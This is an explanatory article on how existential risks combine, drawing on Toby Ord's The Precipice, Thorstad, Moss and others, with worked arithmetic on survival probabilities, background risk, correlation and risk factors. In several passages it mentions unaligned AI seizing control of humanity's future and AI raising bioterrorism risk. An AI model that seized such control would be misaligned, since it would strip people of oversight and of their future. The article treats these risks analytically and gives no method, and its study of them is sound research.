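# Combining existential risks: Toby Ord on why risks multiply and interact

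## Ord's appendix and the rule for combining independent risks

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out would also count. The existential risk from a given cause, such as nuclear war or an asteroid, is the probability that it brings about an existential catastrophe in a stated period, often the next hundred years. Humanity faces several such risks at once. Combined, they give total existential risk, the probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens, whatever its cause.

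Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put that number at about one in six for the coming century. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, wrote the book for general readers and moved much of the technical detail into endnotes and appendices. Chapter 6 covers how the individual risks compare and combine, and Appendix D supplements it with the mathematics. The philosopher Adam Elga ran an experiment with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas L. Griffiths on how people divide a budget among existential risks. He cites the appendix for the surprising result that the best way to divide the budget depends on how likely humanity is to survive each risk in the first place. He also reports Ord's caveat that the effect is small when every risk is close to zero. Both points follow from the rule for combining risks, which takes only a few lines to derive.

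### A common measure

Ord measures the importance of a risk by how much it contributes to total existential risk. This puts dangers as different as war and volcanic eruptions on one scale, but leaves out differences in how bad the resulting catastrophes would be. Following Ord's chapter 6, EA Forum's *Total existential risk* (an encyclopaedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site) justifies this by arguing that those differences are comparatively small. Permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but either is incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential, so existential risks differ in importance mostly because they differ in probability.

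The entry lists two exceptions. The first is a "hellish" catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's potential and also create suffering on an astronomical scale, and would be much worse than extinction. The second comes from Ord, who notes that some risks are more likely to arise in worlds where humanity's potential is high. Artificial intelligence is the obvious example, since it could cause a catastrophe but could also bring humanity closer to the best futures open to it. Judging AI by total existential risk alone leaves out that benefit. The assumption that catastrophes are equally bad is therefore weakest for AI, the largest risk on Ord's list.

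How a catastrophe is dated also matters. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dated an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies from it. If warming passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation fell two centuries later, the catastrophe would be dated to 2110.

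### Why survival probabilities multiply

Two risks are independent if learning whether one occurs doesn't change our estimate of the other's probability. An asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic are nearly independent, because an asteroid's orbit is not evidence about what happens in laboratories. Other pairs are correlated, which changes the total risk, but independence is the natural place to start.

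Take one risk of 10% and another of 20%, and picture 100 equally likely ways the century could go. The first catastrophe strikes in 10 of them and leaves 90. Because the risks are independent, the second catastrophe strikes in the same share of those 90 as of any other group, namely 20%, or 18 of them. That leaves 72. The survival probability, meaning the chance of getting through, is 72%, and the total risk is 28%:

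(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Adding the two risks would give 30%. The sum is too high because the second catastrophe would also strike in 2 of the 10 cases that the first one has already claimed, and addition counts those 2 cases twice. Multiplying the risks themselves gives 2%, which is the chance that both strike. ("Both" needs a loose reading, since humanity cannot go extinct twice. It means that either cause would have been enough without the other.)

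There is a different job for which multiplying the dangers themselves is correct, and it is easy to confuse with this one. When a catastrophe lies at the end of a chain of steps, every step has to happen, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Ord explained the book's 10% estimate for AI this way to Wiblin and colleagues. He gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20% chance that humanity fails to come through the transition in charge of its future. Half of 20% is 10%. With a list of separate catastrophes the position is reversed: any one of them is enough for disaster, and humanity has to get through every one to survive. For any number of independent risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the rule is therefore:

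total existential risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the probability of surviving one risk. The order of the risks makes no difference, and the total risk never exceeds 100%. Adding two risks of 60% would give an impossible 120%, while the rule gives 84%.

A reduction in risk can be described as absolute or relative. An absolute reduction is measured in percentage points, so going from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one point. A relative reduction is measured as a share of the original risk, so the same change is a relative reduction of a tenth. The same relative reduction can mean very different absolute reductions. Halving a 20% risk removes ten points, while halving a 0.1% risk removes 0.05 points. Risk can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of avoiding it, p/(1 − p). A 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8,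 or 1 to 4. Odds and probability are nearly equal for small risks, but a 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1.

### Ord's estimates for the century to 2120

Chapter 6 contains a table of Ord's best guesses about existential risk over the next hundred years. Michael Aird soon added them to a public database alongside other people's estimates. Subtracting each risk from 1 gives the survival probabilities in the right-hand column.

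| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate (2020) | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 96.7% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 96.7% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 98% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
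| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999999% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by human activity, and "unaligned" AI is AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Aird explained in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that the "other" anthropogenic category includes dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird was unsure how much the AI entry covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions the threats of deliberate misuse and a slow slide into AI control, but does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

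The eleven entries add up to 19.0%, or nearly 1 in 5. If they are independent, the survival probabilities multiply to 82.2%, which makes the total risk 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6. Ord's published total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Multiplying comes closer to this than adding does, although Wiblin said in the interview that adding everything together comes to one in six. The remaining difference of about one percentage point is not very meaningful, because Ord rounded the entries and warned that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Nearly all of the total comes from the four largest entries, and the other seven together raise it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

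Adding the risks overstates the total by only 1.1 points here because the overlaps are small. About three quarters of the overlap in Ord's table comes from cases in which AI and some other cause would each have been enough for catastrophe. For two risks the overlap is p₁ × p₂, so doubling both risks doubles their sum but quadruples the overlap. If every entry were three times as high, which Ord's caveat allows, the sum would be 57% and the true total 47%, a gap of almost ten points. If every entry were a third of its value, the two figures would be 6.3% and 6.2%, and addition would be accurate enough.

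Disagreement about the individual estimates changes the total far more than the choice between adding and multiplying. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with the view of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that full extinction by this route is extremely unlikely, though not ruled out. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put AI at 0.05% and engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, according to Aird's database. Replacing only those two entries in Ord's table with Fodor's figures lowers the total from 17.8% to 5.6%, a drop about ten times the error from adding. The substitution is rough, since Fodor's AI figure covers a single path to catastrophe and his pandemic figure covers extinction only.

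Ord's estimate of one in six also takes into account the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure would be about one in three under "business as usual", in which people mostly kept ignoring the risks while humanity's power grew. He expected people to respond as AI and biotechnology matured and near misses made the danger hard to ignore.

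It is also a forecast from 2020. When Ord wrote the book, game-playing agents were the leading work towards general AI, and language models have since taken their place. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new figures, explaining that the originals were heavily rounded and none had moved very far.

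### From one century to the whole future

The same multiplication works across time. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. The centuries need not be independent, provided that r is the risk in each century given that humanity has survived to its start.

At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has an 83% chance of surviving one century, a 48% chance of surviving four and a 16% chance of surviving ten. Adding the risks would make catastrophe certain by the end of the sixth century, when the chance of having survived is still about one in three. But the chance of survival falls fast enough to support Ord's conclusion that humanity "cannot survive many centuries with risk like this". He expects the present period to end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because catastrophe strikes.

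Ord also runs the calculation in reverse to estimate an upper limit on natural risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly two in a billion. The natural risk must have been much lower than 1%, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record suggests it is under 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument assumes that natural risk has not been rising, and it does not apply to dangers that people have only recently created.

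Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 37%. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 37% after a thousand centuries, which is still short compared with the roughly one billion years for which Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable. For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the risk has to keep falling, and fast enough that the risks of all later centuries add up to a limited amount. If the risk started at one in six and halved every century, the total risk over an endless future would be about 30%.

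Ord guesses that humanity has about a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, a figure that Aird also records. Given a five in six chance of getting through this century, this implies at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all later centuries (0.5 divided by 0.833), and so a later risk of at most 40%. The later risk could be lower because humanity might avoid every catastrophe and still fall short of its potential. If it is 40%, adding it to this century's 17% gives 57%, nearly seven points above the true total of 50%.

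## How other risks change the value of reducing one risk

Because survival probabilities multiply, preventing one catastrophe pays off only if humanity also gets through all the others. Suppose a project cuts risk i by d percentage points. The bracket for that risk, (1 − pᵢ), grows by d, and the other brackets stay as they were. The total survival probability therefore rises by:

d × (the product of all the other survival probabilities)

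That product is the chance of getting through the background risk, meaning all the existential risk that the project does not reduce. If the background risk is 10%, cutting the risk of an engineered pandemic by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.9 points. If the background risk is 90%, the same work lowers total risk by only 0.1 points, because in nine out of ten cases where it prevents a catastrophe, something else causes one anyway. In Ord's table, the background risk for engineered pandemics is about 15%, so cutting the pandemic risk by one point lowers total risk by about 0.85 points.

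### Increasing returns

The effect is easiest to see when the risks are very large. If humanity faces four independent risks of 50% each, it has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving them all, so the total risk is 93.75%. Removing one risk lowers the total to 87.5%, removing a second lowers it to 75%, a third to 50%, and the last to zero. The first removal lowers the total by 6.25 percentage points and the last by 50, although the risks removed are the same size. Each removal doubles the chance of survival, and doubling adds more when that chance is already larger.

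Reducing one risk therefore makes it more valuable to reduce the others. A group that can deal with only one of the four achieves eight times as much if other people deal with the remaining three. This comparison leaves out the possibility that further reductions become harder to achieve, which could outweigh their greater value.

With four risks of 5%, the successive gains are 4.3, 4.5, 4.75 and 5 points. The returns still increase, but only slightly.

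### Comparing one risk with another

Removing a risk altogether means cutting it by its full size, pᵢ. If S is the total survival probability before the change, the other survival probabilities multiply to S/(1 − pᵢ), and the gain is:

S × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

S is the same whichever risk we remove, so the importance of each risk is proportional to its odds. The ratio between the two gains is the same if we cut either risk by an equal fraction, such as half, because both gains shrink by the same factor. If we cut either risk by an equal absolute amount d, the gain is d × S/(1 − pᵢ), which is proportional to 1/(1 − pᵢ). The table applies both rules to two pairs of risks, assuming there are no others.

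| The two risks | Gain from removing the larger | Gain from removing the smaller | Ratio for removal or equal relative cuts | Ratio for equal absolute cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 18 points | 8 points | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| 90% and 10% | 81 points | 1 point | 81 | 9 |

A 20% risk is therefore more than twice as important as a 10% risk, and a 90% risk is 81 times as important. Comparing the probabilities directly gives ratios of 2 and 9. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a criticism-writing challenge, compares probabilities this way. It assumes a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AI and a 1 in 100,000 chance from an asteroid, and concludes that removing the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. Comparing the odds gives a ratio of 20,000. The direct comparison leaves out the one case in six in which stopping the asteroid doesn't help because AI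 causes extinction anyway.

The rule for absolute cuts is useful to someone who knows roughly how many percentage points they could take off each risk. In *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, Jonas Moss imagines a person who can devote their career to one cause and lower its risk from p to p − d. That career multiplies the chance of survival by 1 + d/(1 − p), so the best choice is the cause with the largest d/(1 − p). Moss's example puts the risks at 90% for AI, 10% for biological catastrophe and 1% for asteroids. With those figures, a career in biosecurity has to remove nine times as many percentage points as a career in AI safety to be equally valuable, and a career in asteroid defence 9.9 times as many. The person in the example is better at stopping viruses and asteroids than at aligning AI, but AI safety is still their best choice.

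Moss also allows for uncertainty about the sizes of the risks and the reductions. For example, a researcher might either solve the AI problem or achieve nothing, rather than reduce the risk slightly. The rule still holds if we replace p and d with their expected values, provided that the uncertainties about different causes are independent. A one-in-a-million chance of removing a 90% risk then counts the same as a guaranteed reduction of 0.9 in a million.

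The same project to reduce a risk is worth more when the other risks are low. When the circumstances are the same, the largest risk is the best one to work on, because it always has the smallest background risk. It is part of the background for every other risk but not for itself. With risks of 90% and 10%, someone working on the larger risk faces a background risk of only 10%, and someone working on the smaller faces 90%. If we learned that AI was more dangerous than we had thought, reducing pandemic risk by one percentage point would be worth less. Reducing AI risk by one point would be worth as much as before, and halving it would be worth more.

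### How much the effect matters for smaller risks

Vasco Grilo raised a practical objection when commenting on Elga's study. The study's example involved three risks so high that the combined chance of survival was below 0.1%, whereas Grilo thinks humanity is almost certain to avoid extinction in the near term. Elga agreed, pointing to Ord's caveat about risks close to zero, and Grilo replied that 10% is already low enough. If two projects cut risks r₁ and r₂ by c₁ and c₂, the chance of survival rises by:

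(1 − r₂)c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ + c₁c₂

When neither risk exceeds 10%, both brackets are at least 0.9, and for small cuts the last term is negligible. The gain is then close to c₁ + c₂, so money is best spent on whatever removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar.

Elga replied that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small absolute cut to the first risk is worth 10% more than the same cut to the second. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga accepted that the difference is modest for risks below 10%.

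On Ord's estimates, cutting AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 7% more than cutting engineered pandemic risk by one point, which is trivial beside the uncertainty in his figures. The effect becomes important for people who put AI risk at 50% or more, since a point off AI risk is then worth about twice as much as a point off any small risk. Grilo's algebra covers only two risks, but when there are more, the combined risk from the others can be large even if each is modest. With ten risks of 10% each, a small cut to any one of them is worth only 39% of what it would be worth if the other nine didn't exist. Cuts to all ten lose value equally, so the choice between them stays the same, but the case for spending on any of them instead of on something else becomes weaker.

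### Risks that return every century

Surviving this century is worth more if humanity is likely to survive later centuries too. Later risks therefore also count as background risk, and over a long future they can matter far more than this century's other risks.

In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) presented a simple model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this model in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives the century, gains v and faces the same future again, so V = (1 − r)(v + V). Solving for V gives v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20%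 per century, and almost a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival brings v + V, which equals v/r, so the cut is worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. The value of an absolute cut d is d × v/r, so cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

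Thorstad then considers whether reducing risk would be very valuable if each century were worth more than the last. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, a relative cut is worth f × v/r, so pessimism about risk now lowers the value of relative cuts too. In a blog post of the same title, Thorstad concludes that someone who thinks existential risk is 100 times greater than another person does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it. People who argue for reducing the risk by saying it is high may be weakening their own case.

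Increasing returns reappear when reductions last longer. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a 20% risk, a permanent cut of one-tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. A cut of nine-tenths is nine times as large but worth 81 times as much, or 45 centuries.

The same thing happens over shorter periods. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to risks that change over time and to reductions that last for any number of periods. In one example, the risks in three successive periods are 50%, 50% and 20%, and a project halves all three. This raises the chance of surviving the three periods from 20% to 50.6%, a gain of 30.6 percentage points. Three separate projects, each halving the risk in one period while the others stayed the same, would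 gain 10, 10 and 2.5 points, or 22.5 in total.

### Background risk in a biosecurity estimate

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied the argument to a cost estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its initial level. They assumed that a catastrophe would cause the loss of 10¹⁶ years of human life, equivalent to a population of ten billion over a million years. They estimated how often such catastrophes would occur in three ways, which gave three ranges for the cost of saving a year of life. Thorstad recalculated these ranges assuming a total existential risk of 20% in every century, first for a permanent cut in biological risk and then for a cut in this century only.

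| Method | Catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | Permanent cut, 20% total risk | Cut this century only, 20% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The $5 in the first row is probably an error, since the listed inputs give $0.50. With that correction, background risk makes a permanent cut in risk 400 times as expensive per life-year, and a cut in this century alone 2,000 times as expensive. Thorstad compares the results with the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. The first method's range for a permanent cut includes that figure, and every estimate for a cut in this century alone is above it. Some of these higher costs would still be acceptable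 to governments, many of which value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

Nearly all of the change comes from later centuries. The original estimate assumed 10,000 more centuries, but at a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century brings an expected five centuries of value, including this one, which is a two-thousandth as many. If the risk were 1% per century, a permanent cut would cost $0.25–0.50 by the first method, which is within the original range.

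Other risks in the same century matter much less than later risk, and Thorstad's model leaves their effect out. For simplicity, it assumes that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never happen in the same century, so the two risks add, and cutting biological risk by one percentage point cuts total risk by one point. If the risks are independent, the other risks reduce that gain by a little under a fifth, and the first method's range for a cut in this century rises from $250–1,000 to roughly $310–1,240. The simplification therefore makes biosecurity look slightly better than it should.

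### If the dangerous period ends

The assumption of constant risk does most of the work in these results. Ord and others believe instead that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that this could restore a very high value to reducing risk. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the main part of the value of a relative cut now is:

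f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (the value of a safe future)

The first two terms are the reduction in this century's risk, and the third is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. If risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. The value also depends on later risk being very low. If the danger lasts two centuries but later risk is 1% per century, the value falls from 16 centuries to 1.6.

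*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, it makes sense to devote a lot to surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The formula also shows that higher risk makes risk reduction less valuable only in some cases. For a relative cut, r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, the value of the cut keeps rising until the risk reaches 50% per century. Pessimism about the present then strengthens the case for action, as most people would expect, and weakens it only if the danger also lasts a long time.

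Ord's estimates describe a short period of danger like this. The later risk they imply lowers the value of reducing risk now by at most two-fifths. Thorstad doubts the risk will fall so far. If new technology explains why risk is high today, still more powerful technology could raise it further. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would reduce risk by the huge factor required. Thorstad does not assess another route to safety, in which advanced AI gives control of civilisation to a single body able to manage existential risks.

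### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

In economics, background risk can have the opposite effect. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Martin and Pindyck study disasters that reduce consumption but leave people alive to bear the loss. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster as the largest share of present and future consumption that society would give up to prevent it.

Their simplest example has two periods. Consumption today is 1, and each of two catastrophes will certainly halve consumption in the second period unless society averts it. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption. If only one catastrophe threatens, letting it happen gives a total welfare of −(1 + 2) = −3. Averting it by giving up a share w of consumption in both periods gives −2/(1 − w). The two are equal when w is one third, so society would pay up to about 33% of consumption. If a second catastrophe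 will happen anyway, doing nothing leaves consumption at a quarter in the second period, and total welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one catastrophe gives −3/(1 − w), so society would now pay up to 40%.

Background risk has two opposing effects. It makes people poorer, so halving their consumption takes away less in absolute terms, but each unit they lose also reduces their welfare more. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. At a value of 1, the two effects cancel. The example uses 2, and Martin and Pindyck note that estimates in finance and macroeconomics usually range from 2 to 5, so the second effect is larger. In the example, a fall in consumption from 1 to a half reduces welfare by one unit, and a fall from a half to a quarter reduces it by two. Extinction leaves nobody to become poorer,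 so a second cause of extinction adds no further loss.

Averting one catastrophe makes it less valuable to avert the other, which is also the opposite of what happens with extinction risks. Society would pay 40% to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, but only 60% to avert both. After paying for the first, people would give up at most another 33% of what they have left. If averting each one costs 35%, society should therefore avert exactly one, since welfare is −4.62 with one averted, compared with −5 with neither and −4.73 with both.

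Martin and Pindyck's result fits disasters from which the world recovers, such as a severe pandemic, while the product rule fits extinction. A permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to classify. Its survivors would still have something to lose from a later extinction, but Ord's measure gives almost no value to preventing it because humanity's potential would already be lost.

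## Risks that are correlated or affect each other

Multiplying survival probabilities gives the right total only when the risks are independent. For any two risks p and q, however they are connected, the rule is:

total existential risk = p + q − the probability that both would strike

As before, "both" means that either cause would have been enough without the other. If the risks are independent, the probability of both is p × q. In general, it can be as large as the smaller of the two risks and, unless the risks add up to more than 100%, as small as zero. The table shows the effect for risks of 10% and 20%.

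| How the risks are related | Chance that both would strike | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Greatest possible overlap | 10% | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |

Eliminating one of two risks leaves the other at its full size, so the gain is the total risk minus the other risk. If the risks overlap as much as possible, the smaller catastrophe happens only in futures that the larger one would destroy anyway, so preventing only the smaller one does not reduce the total risk. If the risks are mutually exclusive, as Thorstad assumed in his biosecurity calculation, every catastrophe prevented saves a future.

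The eleven risks in Ord's table could combine to anything from 10% to 19.0%, depending on how much they overlap. The total would be 10%, the size of the AI entry alone, if the other risks struck only in futures that AI would have destroyed. It would be 19.0%, the sum of the entries, if the risks were mutually exclusive. Removing the risk of engineered pandemics would lower the total by 3.3 points if the risks were mutually exclusive, by 2.8 points if they were independent, and not at all if engineered pandemics struck only in futures that AI would have destroyed.

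### Ord's three-way test

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that we should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". Two risks are positively correlated if learning that one catastrophe was coming would raise our estimate of the other. Positive correlation makes the risks overlap more, which lowers the total risk and increases the share due to the largest risks. Since the strength of the correlation is unknown, Ord suggests working through a decision three times, assuming in turn that the risks are independent, fully correlated, and fully anticorrelated (overlapping as little as possible). *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list compiled by the four critics of that chapter, includes the questions of whether this procedure is useful and whether anyone can estimate the correlations reliably.

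*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and a rival project would raise the 40% to 80%. If the risks are independent, the first project is better, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. If they are fully correlated, the chance of surviving both equals the lower of the two chances, so the first project is again better, with 9% against 4%. If they are fully anticorrelated, risks this large leave no chance of survival under either project. The second project is never better, so the choice between them doesn't depend on knowing the correlation.

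### A shared cause

Many existential risks depend on how well governments and other institutions work together, and this alone could make them correlated. Suppose humanity is equally likely to coordinate well or badly this century. If it coordinates well, it faces two risks of 5% each, and if it coordinates badly, two risks of 35% each. In either case, the two risks are independent once we know how well humanity coordinates:

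- Good coordination: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%
- Bad coordination: 1 − 0.65 × 0.65 = 57.75%
- Average: 33.75%

Each risk averages 20%. If the two were independent, the total risk would be 36%. Here it is 33.75%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the same badly coordinated futures, so both would occur in 6.25% of cases instead of 4%. Removing one risk lowers the total to 20%, a gain of 13.75 points, compared with 16 if the risks were independent. Removing the other then gains 20 points in either case. Positive correlation therefore strengthens the increasing returns described in the previous section.

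Neither risk affects the other in this example. If we learn only that humanity has avoided the first catastrophe, good coordination looks more likely, and our estimate of the second risk falls from 20% to about 17%. But if a project prevents the first catastrophe without changing coordination, the second risk stays at 20%. Ord drew a similar distinction in 2024 when explaining why climate risk had gone down. Efforts to limit emissions had lowered the risk itself, while better estimates of how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide had only shown that it was lower than people feared.

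There is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a correlation. Even financial firms, which have records of their losses, find that risks that look unrelated in normal times can strike together in a crisis. It is more practical to estimate how large a risk would be under different conditions, as the example does with its 5% and 35%. These estimates are still guesses, but people can debate each one separately and calculate the correlation from them.

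### Risk factors

In the example, guaranteeing good coordination would cut the total risk from 33.75% to 9.75%. This reduction of 24 percentage points is much larger than removing either risk entirely would achieve. Bad coordination is a risk factor, meaning a condition that raises existential risk from other causes.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He asked Wiblin and colleagues to imagine a button that would rule out such a war for the next century, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his one-in-six total is 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual entries in his table. The entry for nuclear war is only 0.1 points, so most of the reduction must come from other risks. Ord expects that without the threat of war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

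Tension can do some of this damage even if no war breaks out. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty against them. The profile estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. That range runs from far below Ord's 1.7 percentage points to slightly above them.

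*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* and related work for treating risks as nearly independent hazards. This criticism applies more to Ord's table, which has no row for great power war, than to his account of risk factors, which puts war on the same scale as the hazards in the table.

The contributions of risks and risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that risk factors overlap, so eliminating one reduces how much can be achieved by eliminating another. In the coordination example, the two risks contribute 13.75 points each and bad coordination contributes 24. These add up to 51.5 points, although the total risk is 33.75%. Once good coordination is certain, removing one of the risks lowers the total risk by only 4.75 points. Increasing returns therefore need not hold between a risk and its underlying cause, because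 dealing with one can make dealing with the other less valuable.

How much a risk factor matters depends mostly on the size of the risks it acts on. In the same interview, Ord guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 as a direct risk. He suggested that even moderate warming might strain governments and international relations enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. On his estimates, this would add about 1.1 points to the total risk. The same proportional increase in the risk from natural pandemics would add only about a thousandth of a point.

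### Compound risks

A compound existential risk arises from two or more distinct events, none of which need be an existential risk alone. *Compound existential risk*, another entry in the EA Forum's encyclopaedia, illustrates the idea with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two of them collided on the runway.

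The product rule misses the danger from combinations of disasters if we apply it only to the existential risk each disaster poses alone. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and humanity would survive either one but not both. Neither poses an existential risk by itself, so the product rule gives a total of zero. The true risk is 1% if the disasters are independent, and preventing either one eliminates it.

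Correlation lowers the total risk when either event is enough to cause a catastrophe, but raises it when both are needed. In this example, where both are needed, full correlation would raise the risk from 1% to 10%. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, since a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten AI safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten techniques give no more protection than one.

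Ord doubts that "double catastrophes" account for much existential risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. A compound risk is large only if the events are likely or strongly correlated. He added that few people had tried to construct the most worrying cases, and that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger danger than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

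The second disaster must also strike before humanity recovers from the first. If recovery takes ten years and each disaster is equally likely to come at any time in the century, then when both happen, they will fall within ten years of each other only 19% of the time. This reduces the 1% risk to 0.19%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that evidence that disruptions reinforce each other does not establish an existential risk. Some interactions allow institutions to contain the damage. Anyone claiming an existential risk also has to explain how the disruptions would lead to extinction, or to a permanent loss of civilisation or human agency, when routes to recovery remain.

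### AI's effects on other risks

AI can be a risk factor as well as a direct risk, and the best evidence of this concerns biology. Ord warned in 2024 that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will try grows with the number of people who are able to.

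*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how language models might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual chance of one with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if the models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase concerns epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't justify multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics by five.

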